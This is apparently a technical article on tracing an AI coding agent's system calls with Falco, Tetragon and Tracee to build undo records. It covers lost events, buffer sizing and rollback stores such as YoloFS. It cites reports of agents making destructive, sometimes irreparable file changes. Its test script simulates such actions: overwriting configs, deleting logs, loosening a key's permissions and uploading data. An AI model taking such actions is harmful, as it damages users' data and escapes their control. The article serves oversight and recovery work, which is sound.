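According to Nigel Douglas of Sysdig, Falco's `libscap` library can also save system-call events in `.scap` files. Sysdig's command-line tool can open these files, and so can Stratoshark, an open-source program modelled on the network analyser Wireshark. A developer can therefore search a finished capture for renames even if nobody planned to look for them beforehand.

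Falco's capture feature starts saving events when a rule matches and stops after a set time, so it misses anything that happened before the match. For an undo record, the rule should match the launch of the agent's command rather than its first suspicious act, and the set time must be longer than the longest command takes. Recording the whole session with Sysdig's tool avoids both problems.

A capture still contains only the system calls that Falco collects, and its file size limits how long it can run. If each event took 200 bytes, the 96-processor host in Falco's sample would write about 67 GB an hour. A single developer's machine would produce far less, but even there the capture should run only while the agent is working.

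### A filter for an undo record

The best filter for an undo record combines two conditions. It keeps changes to the workspace by any process, and changes anywhere on the machine by the agent and its descendants. Each condition covers gaps in the other. For `security_file_permission`, with the same `args` list as the workspace policy, the selectors are:

```yaml
selectors:
- matchArgs:                      # output to terminals and /dev/null
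  - args: [0]
    operator: "Prefix"
    values: ["/dev/null", "/dev/pts/"]
  matchActions:
  - action: NoPost
- matchArgs:                      # important places, any process
  - args: [0]
    operator: "Prefix"
    values: ["/home/dev/app/", "/var/spool/cron/",
             "/etc/cron.d/", "/home/dev/.config/systemd/user/"]
  - args: [1]
    operator: "Equal"
    values: ["2"]
- matchBinaries:                  # the agent's process tree, any path
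  - operator: "In"
    values: ["/usr/local/bin/codex"]
    followChildren: true
  matchArgs:
  - args: [1]
    operator: "Equal"
    values: ["2"]
```

The `NoPost` selector removes only output that no undo tool could reverse. The process-tree selector would also record the agent's writes to pipes and sockets, which the `FileType` condition added in version 1.7.0 can exclude. The hooks for renames, deletions and other changes need the same two conditions, but without the access test and without the final slash on directory prefixes. A rename hook then has three selectors, within the limit of five.

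Run by the agent, `setup.sh` should produce all eight file events under this filter. But a filter on the workspace prefix alone would also produce all eight, so the script can't show whether the process-tree condition works. The agent should run a few more commands in the workspace, one line at a time:

```sh
echo x > ../a; mv ../a b                           # moved in
echo y > c; mv c ../c; echo z >> ../c              # moved out, then changed
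cp /bin/sh mysh; ./mysh -c 'echo w > d'            # unfamiliar interpreter
systemd-run --user --wait sh -c "echo v > $PWD/e"  # through systemd, inside
systemd-run --user --wait sh -c "echo u > $HOME/f" # through systemd, outside
```

The table compares the changes that three filters should record, using the programs `sh` and `python3` for the list:

| Test | Workspace prefix only | List of programs | Combined filter |
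|---|---|---|---|
| `setup.sh`, eight file events | All | Five | All |
| File moved in | The rename | The write | Both |
| File moved out, then changed | All but the last write | Both writes, not the rename | All |
| Unfamiliar interpreter | All | None | All |
| Through systemd, inside the workspace | The write | The write | The write |
| Through systemd, outside the workspace | None | The write | None |

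The combined filter misses the last change because the user's systemd instance starts the process and the file is outside the listed directories. The program list records it only because the process is `sh`. Adding the whole home directory to the prefixes would cover the change, but would also record every file the developer's browser writes. Adding only the few places where a change has lasting effects, such as `/home/dev/.bashrc`, `/home/dev/.gitconfig` and `/home/dev/.ssh/`, would record fewer events. These and the four existing prefixes fit within the limit of eight on Linux 5.3 and later.

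## Lost events: how they arise, how to detect them, how to reduce them

An event can pass the filter and still not reach the log. Suppose the agent runs `make -j8` in one shell and `setup.sh` in another. In step (b) of the script, `mv` renames `settings.json.tmp` to `settings.json`, replacing the old file. If the tracer loses the rename event, the log will contain a write to a temporary file that no longer exists, but no record that `settings.json` was replaced.

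On its way to the disk, the rename event passes through several places where the tracer can lose it:

| Place | What goes wrong | What the log contains |
|---|---|---|
| Hook | The kernel runs the function but skips the eBPF program | Nothing, or a start without a result |
| eBPF program | A map is full, or the program can't read an argument | Nothing, or an empty field |
| Kernel buffer | The daemon has not yet made room | Nothing |
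| Queue in the daemon | Later processing steps are too slow | Nothing |
| Process cache | Tetragon has discarded the details of the process | The event, without the program and its arguments |
| Log file | Rotation deletes old events, or the daemon dies before writing new ones | Nothing |

### Hooks that do not fire

For a kretprobe, the kernel needs a free slot for each call in progress. If none is left, the function runs normally, but the kernel doesn't run the tracer's program when it returns. The kernel normally allows each kretprobe twice as many slots as the machine has processors, with a minimum of 10, so the default is probably much lower than the 4,096 that Trail of Bits gives for Linux 6.4.5. On an eight-processor laptop with 16 slots, sixteen processes waiting to write to full pipes could occupy every slot of a kretprobe on `vfs_write`, and the tracer would get no results for file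 writes until one of them finished. Renames finish quickly, so a kretprobe on `vfs_rename` is much less likely to run out. Fexit programs don't use these slots.

The kernel also skips a kprobe program if another one is already running on the same processor, for instance when an interrupt arrives partway through. `sudo bpftool prog show` counts these skips as `recursion_misses`. According to Trail of Bits, missed probe calls are rare, hard to debug and impossible for the tool's developers to prevent. A program that saves a rename's old name in a map for the return hook may also fail to store it because the map is full, and the result is then reported without the old name.

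### Perf buffers and ring buffers

Tracers use two kinds of buffer to pass events to the daemon. The older perf buffer has a separate buffer for each processor, while the BPF ring buffer is a single buffer that all processors can share. Tetragon added support for the ring buffer in version 1.6 (October 2025) and uses it by default on Linux 5.11 and later. On older kernels it uses perf buffers.

A shared ring buffer uses memory better than per-processor perf buffers. With eight perf buffers of 8 MiB each, the tracer reserves 64 MiB, but a package install that writes files from one thread can use only the 8 MiB buffer of the processor it is running on. A shared ring buffer of 64 MiB could absorb a burst eight times as large.

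Perf buffers and ring buffers also differ in the order in which the daemon reads events. In step (b), the shell might write `settings.json.tmp` on processor 0 and `mv` might rename it on processor 3. With perf buffers, the daemon may read the rename before the write, so it has to sort the events by timestamp. A ring buffer shared by all processors keeps events in the order in which the eBPF programs reserved space, so the write comes first. Falco's modern probe by default uses one ring buffer for every two processors, so its daemon still has to merge several streams.

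When either buffer is full, the agent's program keeps running and the kernel drops the new event. With a perf buffer, the kernel counts the dropped events and puts the count into the buffer along with the next event that fits. A loss at the end of a session can therefore stay unreported until the same processor produces another event. With a ring buffer, the attempt to send the event returns an error, and the tracer's eBPF program has to count the dropped events. Ftrace, the kernel's built-in tracer, instead overwrites its oldest entries without warning. *WOOTdroid* (2026) gives this as a reason for tracing Android phones with eBPF.

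### How long a buffer lasts

If events arrive faster than the daemon reads them, the buffer fills at the difference between the two rates:

```text
time to overflow = buffer size / (event size × (arrival rate − reading rate))
```

An 8 MiB buffer holds 8,388,608 bytes. If 200-byte events arrive at 100,000 per second and the daemon reads 60,000 per second, the buffer gains 40,000 events, or 8,000,000 bytes, per second. It fills after 1.05 seconds, and from then on the kernel drops 40,000 events per second.

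A buffer of 16 MiB lasts 2.1 seconds and saves 41,943 more events. How much that helps depends on the length of the burst:

| Buffer | Time to overflow | Lost in a 2-second burst | Lost in a 60-second build |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 MiB | 1.05 s | 19% | 39.3% |
| 16 MiB | 2.1 s | None | 38.6% |
| 64 MiB | 8.4 s | None | 34.4% |
| 512 MiB | 67 s | None | None |

Doubling the buffer prevents all event loss in the short burst but almost none in the long build. The 512 MiB buffer prevents all loss in the build, but at the end it still holds 2.4 million unread events, which take the daemon another 40 seconds to read.

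Halving the event size to 100 bytes helps at least as much as doubling the buffer, and probably more, because the daemon also has less data to process. If a stricter filter reduces the arrival rate to 60,000 events per second, the buffer never overflows.

The formula treats both rates as constant. In a real build, the daemon competes with eight compilers for processor time, so its reading rate can drop just as arrivals peak. With perf buffers, the calculation applies to each processor separately.

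### After the buffer

Tetragon's daemon reads events from the buffer into a queue for the code that adds context and writes the log. If that code falls behind, for example because the disk is slow, the queue fills and Tetragon drops events there too. Tracee can keep a cache in the daemon's memory, and Aqua Security says the kernel buffer loses events only once this cache is full. The cache helps with bursts, but it can't help for long if the user pipes Tracee's output into a slow program such as `jq`.

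Tetragon also keeps the details of each process in a fixed-size cache. When a large build launches thousands of processes, Tetragon may discard older entries to make room, which could include the entry for an agent that started hours ago. The agent's later writes would still reach the log, but without the program's path and arguments, so the undo tool would have to find the agent's launch event by other means.

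Log rotation deletes events that the daemon has already written, so no loss counter includes them. The developer can check for this by confirming that the oldest event in the log is from before the session.

If the daemon crashes or is killed, the events still in memory are also lost. In their 2024 paper *eAudit*, about a tracer of the same name, Sekar, Kimm and Aich measured this backlog for sysdig, the capture tool that shares its libraries with Falco. They killed a running benchmark at a random moment and counted the records that sysdig wrote afterwards, which came to about 186,000 for a test that simulates a mail server. An undo tool that reads the log as soon as a command ends can miss such a backlog even if the tracer loses nothing, so it should wait until the log stops growing.

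### What researchers have measured

Measuring loss requires knowing how many events a program should produce, so Sekar and colleagues used simple benchmarks with known numbers of system calls. One was postmark, a mail-server test, and another ran `/bin/echo` repeatedly. They logged 80 kinds of system call, including every read and write, and added pauses to the benchmarks until the tools could keep up.

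Even with one thread, sysdig captured everything only after the benchmarks were slowed by a factor of about three. CamFlow, a research tracer that needs a modified kernel, required them to be slowed by a factor of 8 to 16, and began to lose records when its daemon reached 100% of a processor. The Linux audit daemon, auditd, lost nothing but made the benchmarks take five to eight times as long.

On a 12-core machine, Tetragon and Tracee each lost about 90% of postmark's events, while sysdig lost about 60%. Tetragon and Tracee also lost a significant share while compiling the Linux kernel, the test closest to an agent's build, where sysdig lost almost nothing. To check whether their own Tetragon policy was at fault, Sekar and colleagues repeated postmark with an example policy that ships with Tetragon and got essentially the same results.

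Their own tracer, eAudit, lost no events in any test, including one with about 17 million system calls per second. This is partly because its records are small, averaging 17 bytes, compared with 175 for sysdig and 850 for auditd. Most of the rest is due to batching. On the 12-core machine, putting a message in the ring buffer took about 0.8 microseconds and waking the daemon took about 2.9. Doing both for every call takes about 3.7 microseconds, which limits a tracer to a few hundred thousand calls per second.

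eAudit instead collects *p* records on each processor, sends them as one message, and wakes the daemon once every *w* messages. The cost per record falls to:

```text
cost = queue time / p + wake time / (w × p)
     = 0.8 / 100 + 2.9 / 800
     ≈ 0.01 microseconds
```

Without batching, eAudit lost up to 60% of events on 12 cores even though it used a ring buffer. With 18 or more records per message, it lost none.

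Larger batches leave more records in memory, where a crash or an attacker can destroy them. With *N* processors, up to (*N* + *w*) × *p* records can be waiting. Sekar and colleagues chose *w* by minimising the cost multiplied by this backlog. The batch size *p* cancels out, which leaves:

```text
(queue time + wake time / w) × (N + w)
smallest at w = √(N × wake time / queue time)
```

That gives a value between 6 and 7 for the 12-core machine. The default is 8 because results hardly changed for values between 5 and 10.

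The Tetragon and Tracee figures are out of date. Sekar and colleagues tested versions from about 2023, before Tetragon switched to the ring buffer, and tried to record nearly every system call on the machine. A policy that records only changes sends far fewer events. But eAudit itself lost events without batching, which shows that a ring buffer alone does not prevent overload. *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance* (Houssel, Levillain and colleagues, 2026) reviewed eight research systems and five capture tools and concluded that most still cannot guarantee that events reach the log.

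A process that floods the tracer can also cause other processes' events to be lost. *Auditing Frameworks Need Resource Isolation* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) calls such a process a super producer. Its test script started one process per core, each making write calls in a loop for 30 seconds. Sysdig's losses rose from 31–33% of events on one core to 98.5–98.9% on 32 cores, because a single thread in its daemon had to serve all the cores.

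They then raised sysdig's buffers to 768 MB per core, the largest size that did not crash the machine. The buffers took up about 24 GB of the machine's 64 GB across 32 cores, and sysdig still lost 86% to 88% of events. The overflow formula predicts roughly this result. At 1.6 million events per second per core and about 175 bytes per event, 768 MB fills in just under three seconds, a tenth of the test.

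In another experiment, Jiang and colleagues overloaded one web application and then broke into a second one on the same server. Sysdig recorded nothing of the attacker's connection in any of 120 attempts. With the two applications in separate cgroups, it still recorded nothing of the connection in 115 of 120 attempts, because both applications shared one daemon. For the same reason, giving each of the agent's commands its own cgroup through a wrapper doesn't stop a build from causing events from `setup.sh` to be lost.

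Jiang and colleagues also found that auditd lost nearly all events under load, while Sekar and colleagues found that it lost none. The results probably differ because of a setting that makes processes wait when auditd's queue is full. If the wait is too short, auditd drops events. If it is long enough, the program slows down instead.

Two tracers from 2026 were designed from the start to measure lost events. One of them, *SchedBlame* (2026), records how containers compete for processor time. It counts both failed submissions and the records lost with them, since one failed batch can contain many records. It also reports the peak fill levels of its buffer and queue. For an undo record, a peak of 95% with no loss would mean that the log is complete, but that the log of a slightly larger build may not be.

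*uringscope* (2026) traces io_uring. At a million requests per second, two of its hooks alone would produce two million events per second, so by default it adds up the data in kernel maps, and its daemon reads the totals once at the end. The same technique can provide a backup list of changed files:

```sh
sudo env BPFTRACE_MAX_MAP_KEYS=200000 bpftrace -e '
fentry:vmlinux:security_file_permission /args.mask & 2/ {
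  @[args.file->f_inode->i_sb->s_dev, args.file->f_inode->i_ino] = count(); }'
```

When stopped with Ctrl-C, this command prints a device number, an inode number and a count for each object written to. A thousand writes to one file take up one map entry instead of producing a thousand events. The list doesn't show process names or the order of the writes, and the map can also fill up, but the list can reveal a changed file whose events the tracer lost.

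### Loss counters

A counter gives the number of lost events but doesn't identify them. If Tetragon reports three lost events during `setup.sh`, they could all be harmless process exits, or they could include the rename in step (b).

The table lists the counters for each place. The Tetragon names come from the *v1.2.0 Releases notes*. That release renamed most of them, so older dashboards may query names that no longer exist.

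| Place | Tetragon | Falco |
|---|---|---|
| Hook | Metrics for missed probes, by policy and attach point | None in the sample |
| Kernel program and buffer | `tetragon_bpf_missed_events_total`, `tetragon_observer_ringbuf_events_lost_total` | `scap.n_drops`, `scap.n_drops_buffer_total`, `scap.n_drops_page_faults` |
| Queue in the daemon | `tetragon_observer_ringbuf_queue_events_lost_total` | None in the sample |
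| Process details | `tetragon_process_cache_evicted_total`, `tetragon_process_cache_misses_total`, `tetragon_events_missing_process_info_total` | None in the sample |

With Tetragon on a ring buffer, the user should watch `tetragon_bpf_missed_events_total` in particular. The kernel does not report ring buffer losses to the daemon's reader, so `tetragon_observer_ringbuf_events_lost_total` may stay at zero while events disappear. Outside Kubernetes, the user may have to start Tetragon with `--metrics-server localhost:2112` before this command works:

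```sh
curl -s http://localhost:2112/metrics | grep -E 'lost|missed|evicted|misses|missing'
```

Falco writes its counters to the log if the user enables its metrics and sets `kernel_event_counters_enabled: true`. In the 96-processor sample on Falco's page, the kernel side sent 974 events per second per processor, and every drop counter was zero. Between two snapshots an hour apart, the kernel side counted 336.8 million events and the daemon counted 336.0 million. The page doesn't explain the 0.2% gap. The daemon may deliberately skip some events, but the totals can evidently differ even when the drop counters are zero.

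Falco also divides its drops into rough categories, such as `open_exit`, `execve_exit` and `dir_file_exit`. `dir_file_exit` probably covers operations such as renames and deletions, so a non-zero count there is the most worrying for an undo record. The categories do not cover every drop, so the total can be higher than their sum.

Tracee prints the warning "events dropped due to buffer overflow", according to Aqua Security's *Troubleshooting*. The warning goes to Tracee's diagnostic output, which the user has to save along with the events.

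If a root process saves the counters every second with a timestamp, the developer can narrow a loss down to the commands running then. Numbering the events would locate losses more precisely. eAudit's records include sequence numbers, so a jump from 5,017 to 5,021 would mean that three events were lost between those two records.

### Settings that reduce loss

Falco sets its buffer size by preset number, and each step doubles the size. The default, preset 4, is 8 MB. For large machines with the modern probe, the Falco project suggests preset 6 or 7 and four or six processors per buffer, set through `cpus_for_each_buffer`. Tracee's `--perf-buffer-size` sets the size in memory pages. Aqua Security's example value of 1,024 pages is 4 MiB per processor and seems to match the default in recent versions, so a user who sees the warning will probably need a larger value. Tetragon has used `--rb-size-total`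 for the buffer size and `--rb-queue-size` for the queue length, and `tetragon --help` shows the current options. Before Tetragon switched to the ring buffer, its default was about 64 KB per processor, which fills in eight milliseconds at the rates in the worked example.

A larger buffer won't help if the daemon is permanently too slow. In the Falco GitHub discussion *Introduce conditional kernel-side event filtering*, a user reported heavy losses on 128-processor servers that produced over 21 million events per second. A Falco contributor estimated that Falco could handle about 100,000 per second with acceptable losses, and 60,000 to 70,000 with none. Doubling the buffers and sharing each between six processors instead of two made no visible difference. A patch that filtered by path inside the kernel reduced the drop rate by about 30% on one busy system.

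Under Falco's guidance, losing 1% to 2% of events is also acceptable on a fleet's busiest servers. For an agent that installs 20,000 files, a 1% loss would leave 200 files out of the record.

When events are recorded for undo, the program can be slowed down to reduce losses, which is usually not an option on a production server. Few developers would mind if a build took 70 seconds instead of 60. The agent can run `make -j4` instead of `make -j8`, or the wrapper around its shell can add `-p CPUQuota=400%` to `systemd-run`, which limits each command to the equivalent of four processors. The quota works only if the machine lets user services control processor time. Both measures make events arrive more slowly and give the daemon more time to read them.

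Jiang and colleagues built the same trade-off into NoDrop, a research tracer in which each thread processes its own events whenever its buffer fills. A thread that produces too many events therefore delays itself, and NoDrop lost no events in their tests. It uses a kernel module instead of eBPF.

### A load test

The developer can find out whether a setup loses events by running a script with known effects during a heavy build. This one should run from the agent's shell in the workspace, on a project that takes at least a minute to compile:

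```sh
#!/bin/sh
d=losstest1                      # use a new name for each run
mkdir "$d" || exit 1
make -j"$(nproc)" > /dev/null 2>&1 &
i=1
while [ $i -le 2000 ]; do
  echo $i > "$d/t$i"
  mv "$d/t$i" "$d/f$i"
  [ $((i % 2)) -eq 0 ] && rm "$d/f$i"
  i=$((i + 1))
done
kill -0 $! && echo "build still running"
wait
```

The script makes 2,000 writes, 2,000 renames and 1,000 deletions, and launches 3,000 programs. Afterwards `ls losstest1 | wc -l` should print 1000, which confirms that the script worked. If the script doesn't print "build still running", the build ended too early to test anything.

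Once the log has stopped growing, the developer can compare it with the expected list. For writes under the Tetragon workspace policy, run outside the workspace:

```sh
sudo sh -c 'cat /var/log/tetragon/*.log' |
  jq -r 'select(.process_kprobe.function_name == "security_file_permission")
         | .process_kprobe.args[0].file_arg.path' | sort -u > logged
seq -f '/home/dev/app/losstest1/t%g' 2000 | sort > expected
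comm -13 logged expected
```

The last command prints every file whose write is missing from the log. Renames and deletions need the same comparison with their own function names. The developer should also list the files that changed during the build, using `find` with `-newerct`, and compare that list with the log. A file that the build wrote under a temporary name and then renamed will appear to be missing from the log until the developer accounts for the rename.

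If files are missing from the log and the loss counters have risen, the tracer was overloaded. If files are missing but the counters haven't risen, the more likely causes are log rotation, a rate limit or a hook that didn't fire. If the counters have risen but no files are missing, the tracer lost events from other processes, perhaps the build itself, and could just as easily lose the script's events next time.

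The test is worth running once with a deliberately tiny buffer, such as Falco's preset 1. Some files should go missing and the counters should rise. If the counters stay at zero, the developer is reading the wrong ones.

If a tracer records all 5,000 file events in a test, its true loss rate would be below 0.06% with 95% confidence if losses were independent. Because real losses cluster, the result holds only for loads no heavier than the test load.

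### When a session has lost events

If any loss counter rises during a session, or the daemon restarts, the undo tool should treat the log as incomplete and compare the files directly. Process-cache evictions are an exception because they affect only the attribution of events and don't remove them.

Comparing files requires a list from before the session, because a deleted file leaves nothing to find afterwards. A root process can save one for the workspace in a directory that the agent can't write to:

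```sh
find /home/dev/app -printf '%p\t%i\t%m\t%s\t%C@\n' | sort > /var/lib/agent-undo/before
```

Each line contains a path, inode number, mode, size and ctime. After the session, the developer runs the same command with a different output file and compares the two lists with `diff`. For `setup.sh`, the inode number of `settings.json` changes from 102 to 105, `old.log` appears only in the first list, and the mode of `deploy.key` changes from 600 to 644. If the log has no rename event for `settings.json`, the undo tool has found a lost event.

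The comparison shows the net result for each file but not who changed it, so the tool should ask the developer about any difference that the log doesn't explain. It also covers only the directories on the list, so finding a lost crontab edit takes a second list for `/var/spool/cron`. A list of files can't reveal a lost connection event, such as the upload in step (f). For that, the developer can only look for the `curl` launch event, which the tracer may have kept, or check proxy or firewall logs for traffic during the seconds when the counter rose.

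## Working backwards from the log: what can be reversed and what cannot

Suppose the log of `setup.sh` is complete and every event in it traces back to the agent's command. The log shows that the shell cut `config.yaml` from 24 bytes to zero and then wrote 11. It doesn't contain the original 24 bytes, so the developer can't restore the file from it. File events from all three tracers record that a file changed and, with extra settings, what a program wrote to it, but rarely what the file held before.

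The developer can reverse some operations anyway, because their inverse (the operation that cancels them) needs only names and numbers.

### What each inverse needs

In the last column, "by configuration" means that the user has to add a hook or an option.

| Operation | Inverse | What the inverse needs | Do the tracers supply it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create a file or link | Delete it | Path, inode, evidence that this operation created it | By configuration |
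| Rename to an unused name | Rename back | Both paths, inode | By configuration |
| Rename over an existing file | Rename back, restore the replaced file | Both paths, the replaced file's contents and metadata | Contents not at all, the rest by configuration |
| Write | Put back the old bytes | Old contents | Not at all |
| Truncate | Put back the old bytes | Old size and contents | Size by configuration, contents not at all |
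| Delete a file's only name | Create the file again | Path, contents, mode, owner, timestamps | Contents not at all, the rest by configuration |
| Delete one of several hard links | Link the old name to the inode again | Old path, inode, a surviving path | By configuration; a search finds the surviving path |
| Remove a directory | Create it again | Path, mode, owner | By configuration |
| Change mode, owner or timestamps | Set the old values | Old values | By configuration |
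| Change an extended attribute | Set the old value | Old value | Not at all |
| Start a process | Stop it | Process number and start time | By default in Tetragon |
| Kill a process | Start it again | Program, arguments, directory, environment, memory | Memory not at all, environment by configuration, the rest by default in Tetragon |
| Send data | None; a further request may offset it | What the receiver did with the data | Not at all |

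Old metadata is the easiest missing field to add. System-call events in Falco and Tracee contain the new mode, because that is the argument of the call. In Tetragon, the `resolve` option can also read the old mode from the inode before the kernel changes it:

```yaml
- call: "security_path_chmod"
  syscall: false
  args:
  - index: 0
    type: "path"
  - index: 1
    type: "uint16"
    label: "new_mode"
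  - index: 0
    type: "uint16"
    resolve: "dentry.d_inode.i_mode"
    label: "old_mode"
  selectors:
  - matchArgs:
    - args: [0]
      operator: "Prefix"
      values: ["/home/dev/app/"]
```

Tetragon can record at most five values per hook, and a rename uses all of them. Four are the directory and name for both the old and new paths, and the fifth can be the inode number of the replaced file. The moved file's inode number then has to come from an earlier event, such as the one for its creation.

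### Captured contents are the new contents

By default, Tetragon copies at most 4,096 bytes of the text that a program passes to `write`, so it would lose 97% of a 128 KiB block. Setting `maxData: true` raises the limit enough to keep the whole block. An example in Tetragon's documentation hooks `write` for the SSH server to record what users wrote to their terminals.

Tracee can save written data as files. Aqua Security's *Getting Started with Forensics*, written for an older version, describes the option `--capture write='/tmp/*'`, which accepts up to three path filters. In its example, Tracee saves the text written by `echo write testing 123 > /tmp/testing.txt` in a file called `write.dev-271581185.inode-1966101`. The name contains the device and inode but no timestamp, so data from two commands that write to the same file probably ends up in one saved copy.

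Both features save the new bytes, so they produce what database engineers call a redo log, rather than an undo log, which records old values. A redo log can still help recover old contents if a backup exists. If last night's backup contains `config.yaml` and the capture contains every write since, replaying the writes up to 10:00 recreates the 24 bytes, but a single missing write would make the result wrong.

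Tracee's option for capturing reads can save the old contents of some files by accident. An agent's editing tool usually reads a file before changing it, so a capture of that read would contain the earlier version. In step (a) of `setup.sh`, however, the shell overwrites `config.yaml` without reading it.

### Truncation comes before the first write

The shell's `>` empties `config.yaml` as part of the open:

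```text
point in the kernel             size of config.yaml
security_file_open starts       24
security_file_truncate starts   24
truncation finishes              0
write finishes                  11
```

A program attached to the write can't capture the old text, however much data it copies. A daemon that copies the file when it receives the open event would usually be too late as well, because the truncation follows within microseconds.

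An older Linux interface, fanotify, can pause a file open until a daemon responds, which gives the daemon time to copy the file. It can't do this for deletions or renames, so it would save the old `config.yaml` but not `old.log` or the old `settings.json`.

### What an eBPF program could save in time

An eBPF program on one of the first two hooks above runs while the old text still exists, so it can save the file's mode, owner and size in a few bytes. On newer kernels it can also get a hash of the file from IMA. The hash can confirm that a backup copy is the version the agent overwrote, but it can't be used to rebuild the file.

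eBPF programs have only recently been able to read file contents. According to eBPF Docs' *KFunc bpf_dynptr_from_file*, a kernel function now gives them read-only access to an open file. If part of the file isn't in memory, a sleepable program waits for it, while other programs get the error `-EFAULT`. Yatsenko (2025), in *Merge branch 'bpf-introduce-file-dynptr'*, lists finding symbols in executables and capturing stack traces as the function's initial uses. Using it to save before-images would run into several problems.

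The function needs an open file. The hooks for deletions and renames receive a directory and a name, and an eBPF program can't open the file itself, so the function can't be used to read the old contents in steps (b) and (c).

A truncation can erase a file's contents before a recorder reads them. The feature's test (*file_reader.c* in Debian's Linux 6.19.6 source) hooks file opens but reads in a callback that runs later, just before the kernel returns to the program. A truncating open has already emptied the file by then. To save the contents, a recorder would have to read them inside the hook, which would keep the agent's program waiting. The shell also opens the file for writing only, and the kernel may refuse to read from a file opened that way.

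The volume of data is also a problem. Yatsenko explains that the kernel copies everything into a buffer that the eBPF program provides, and the test's buffer holds 256,000 bytes. A 50 MB database would take 196 pieces of that size, and each has to pass through the ring buffer to the daemon. If the ring buffer is full, the program can't wait for space, and one lost piece makes the before-image useless. Eight compilers opening files at the same moment would also need eight buffers.

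The method could work for configuration files of a few kilobytes. For anything larger, it takes less overhead to have the filesystem keep the old blocks in place, as a reflink copy does.

### Stores that keep the old contents

The practical remedy is to pair the log with a store that preserves old file contents. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) studied 290 public reports of agents misusing files. Among the reports with a clear outcome, 40% described harm that could not be fully repaired, 29% a recovery that took substantial effort, and 31% an easy recovery. People tend to report the bad cases, so these shares are a poor guide to ordinary sessions.

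Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a Linux filesystem that sits between the agent and the real one. When the agent opens an existing file for writing, YoloFS copies it to a separate area, and later writes go to the copy. The original stays untouched until the user commits the session. A journal records each change along with the path's "previous backing", meaning where its contents were before. For `setup.sh` it should look roughly like this:

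```text
step  journal record                              previous backing
(a)   stage config.yaml as file 1                 original config.yaml
(b)   stage settings.json.tmp as file 2           none
      rename settings.json.tmp to settings.json   file 2; original settings.json
(c)   delete old.log                              original old.log
```

The truncating open in step (a) produces the first record, and the write that follows produces none. The rename record has two previous backings, one for each name, so it includes the replaced file, which tracers tend to omit.

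YoloFS also takes a snapshot after each command and shows the agent what changed. In 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, Claude Code with YoloFS noticed the damage and reversed it in eight. In the other three, Claude Code accepted the changes, but they stayed staged, so the user could still reject them. In one of these, a deployment script had copied the source directory elsewhere and deleted the original. The projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code, so an agent might notice less in a large one. In a test based on real Linux kernel development, YoloFS was as fast as ext4 except for 3.5 extra seconds to commit more than 100,000 files.

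YoloFS can't undo an upload or stop a server, and a commit discards the original files. The operations that Zhong and colleagues describe don't include mode changes, so step (d) needs a test. If the developer edits the original `config.yaml` during the session, a commit would overwrite that edit with the agent's copy. A process that an outside daemon starts for the agent may write directly to the real filesystem.

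*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saves the workspace in a separate git repository at every model call and tool call. To go back to a snapshot, it deletes files that the snapshot lacks and checks out the snapshot's files. GPT-5.4 succeeded on 62.2% of 82 engineering tasks when it simply continued, and on 87.8% with AgentRewind. This shows that going back helps an agent finish its work, but the test didn't measure how completely AgentRewind restores a workspace.

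Zhuang and colleagues acknowledge that AgentRewind doesn't reverse network requests or changes outside the workspace. It doesn't restore empty directories, a `.git` directory at the workspace root or any permission bit except the executable one. Modes 600 and 644 differ only in read permissions, so `deploy.key` would stay at 644. AgentRewind also skips files such as `.env` and secrets, which could include the key.

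OpenDev, an open-source coding agent, keeps an undo list of its latest 50 operations, and each entry holds a file's contents from before the operation (Bui, 2026, *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal*). The list covers only edits made through the agent's own tools. Running a script with `sh setup.sh`, for example, adds no entry, so an undo from this list alone would reverse the last edit the agent made before running the script.

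To cover changes made by shell commands, OpenDev also saves the project in a hidden git repository at each step that modifies files. The repository omits files matched by the project's `.gitignore`, which often includes `*.log`. It is in the user's home directory, where the agent's own commands can probably delete it.

The table shows what each store should restore after `setup.sh`:

| Step | YoloFS, before commit | AgentRewind | OpenDev's hidden repository |
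|---|---|---|---|
| (a) `config.yaml` overwritten | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| (b) `settings.json` replaced | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| (c) `old.log` deleted | Yes | Yes | Not if `.gitignore` lists it |
| (d) `deploy.key` mode changed | Needs a test | No | No |
| (e) Server started | No | No | No |
| (f) Configuration uploaded | No | No | No |

*DeltaBox* (2026) covers step (e) as well, because it rolls back the processes in an agent's sandbox along with the files. No store on the developer's machine can cover step (f).

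### What the log adds to a store

A store gives a file's contents at two moments, and the log adds the order of the changes in between and the process that made each one. If `config.yaml` differs from the saved copy, the log can therefore show whether the agent or the developer changed it, which isn't possible from the store alone.

The order also matters when the developer wants to undo an old command but keep newer ones. If the agent ran `setup.sh` and then a second command that rewrote part of `settings.json`, restoring the copy from before the script would also remove the second change. The log shows the second write, so the undo tool can warn the developer before restoring the file.

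Zhong and colleagues found harm outside the project in 42% of the cases they analysed. A workspace snapshot omits files there, but a log with a broad enough filter at least lists them. The developer can then add the most important places, such as the crontab directory, to the store.

A system can also use the log to decide what to save. Zhong and colleagues describe Crab, which uses eBPF to find out what an agent's commands did to the machine and saves the filesystem selectively. For example, it can skip a snapshot after a command that only read files.

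A log can correct a store's list of changed files. *Aegis OS* (2026), which gives each coding agent its own copy of a project, can miss an edit if the agent changes a file without changing its size and resets its modification time. The write event would still be in the log, and the file's ctime would have changed.

### Reversing `setup.sh`, newest effect first

Working from newest to oldest puts each object back into the state that the next inverse expects. Here the script ran at 10:00, the developer changed the port in `config.yaml` at 10:01, and the undo starts at 10:05 with the server still running. A root helper copied the workspace just before the script and again just after it, on the same filesystem and in a directory only root can open:

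```sh
cp -a --reflink=auto /home/dev/app /home/.agent-undo/setup-before
```

If the loss counters rose during the session, the developer first has to compare the files directly and fill the gaps in the log.

**Step (e), the server.** The server started before the upload, but it has to stop first because it can keep changing files while the undo runs. If each command has its own cgroup, one command stops everything the script left running:

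```sh
systemctl --user stop "agent-$ID.scope"
```

`python3 -m http.server` only reads files, so nothing else needs reversing. A development server that builds pages or fills a database would leave its own writes behind, and some could be newer than the developer's edit. Stopping it does not undo them. The developer can list them by the server's `exec_id`:

```sh
sudo sh -c 'cat /var/log/tetragon/*.log' |
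  jq -r --arg id "$SERVER_ID" 'select(.process_kprobe.process.exec_id == $id
    and .process_kprobe.function_name == "security_file_permission")
    | .time + " " + .process_kprobe.args[0].file_arg.path'
```

Each file in this list then needs the same treatment as the script's own changes. The identifiers of any other programs the server launched need the same search.

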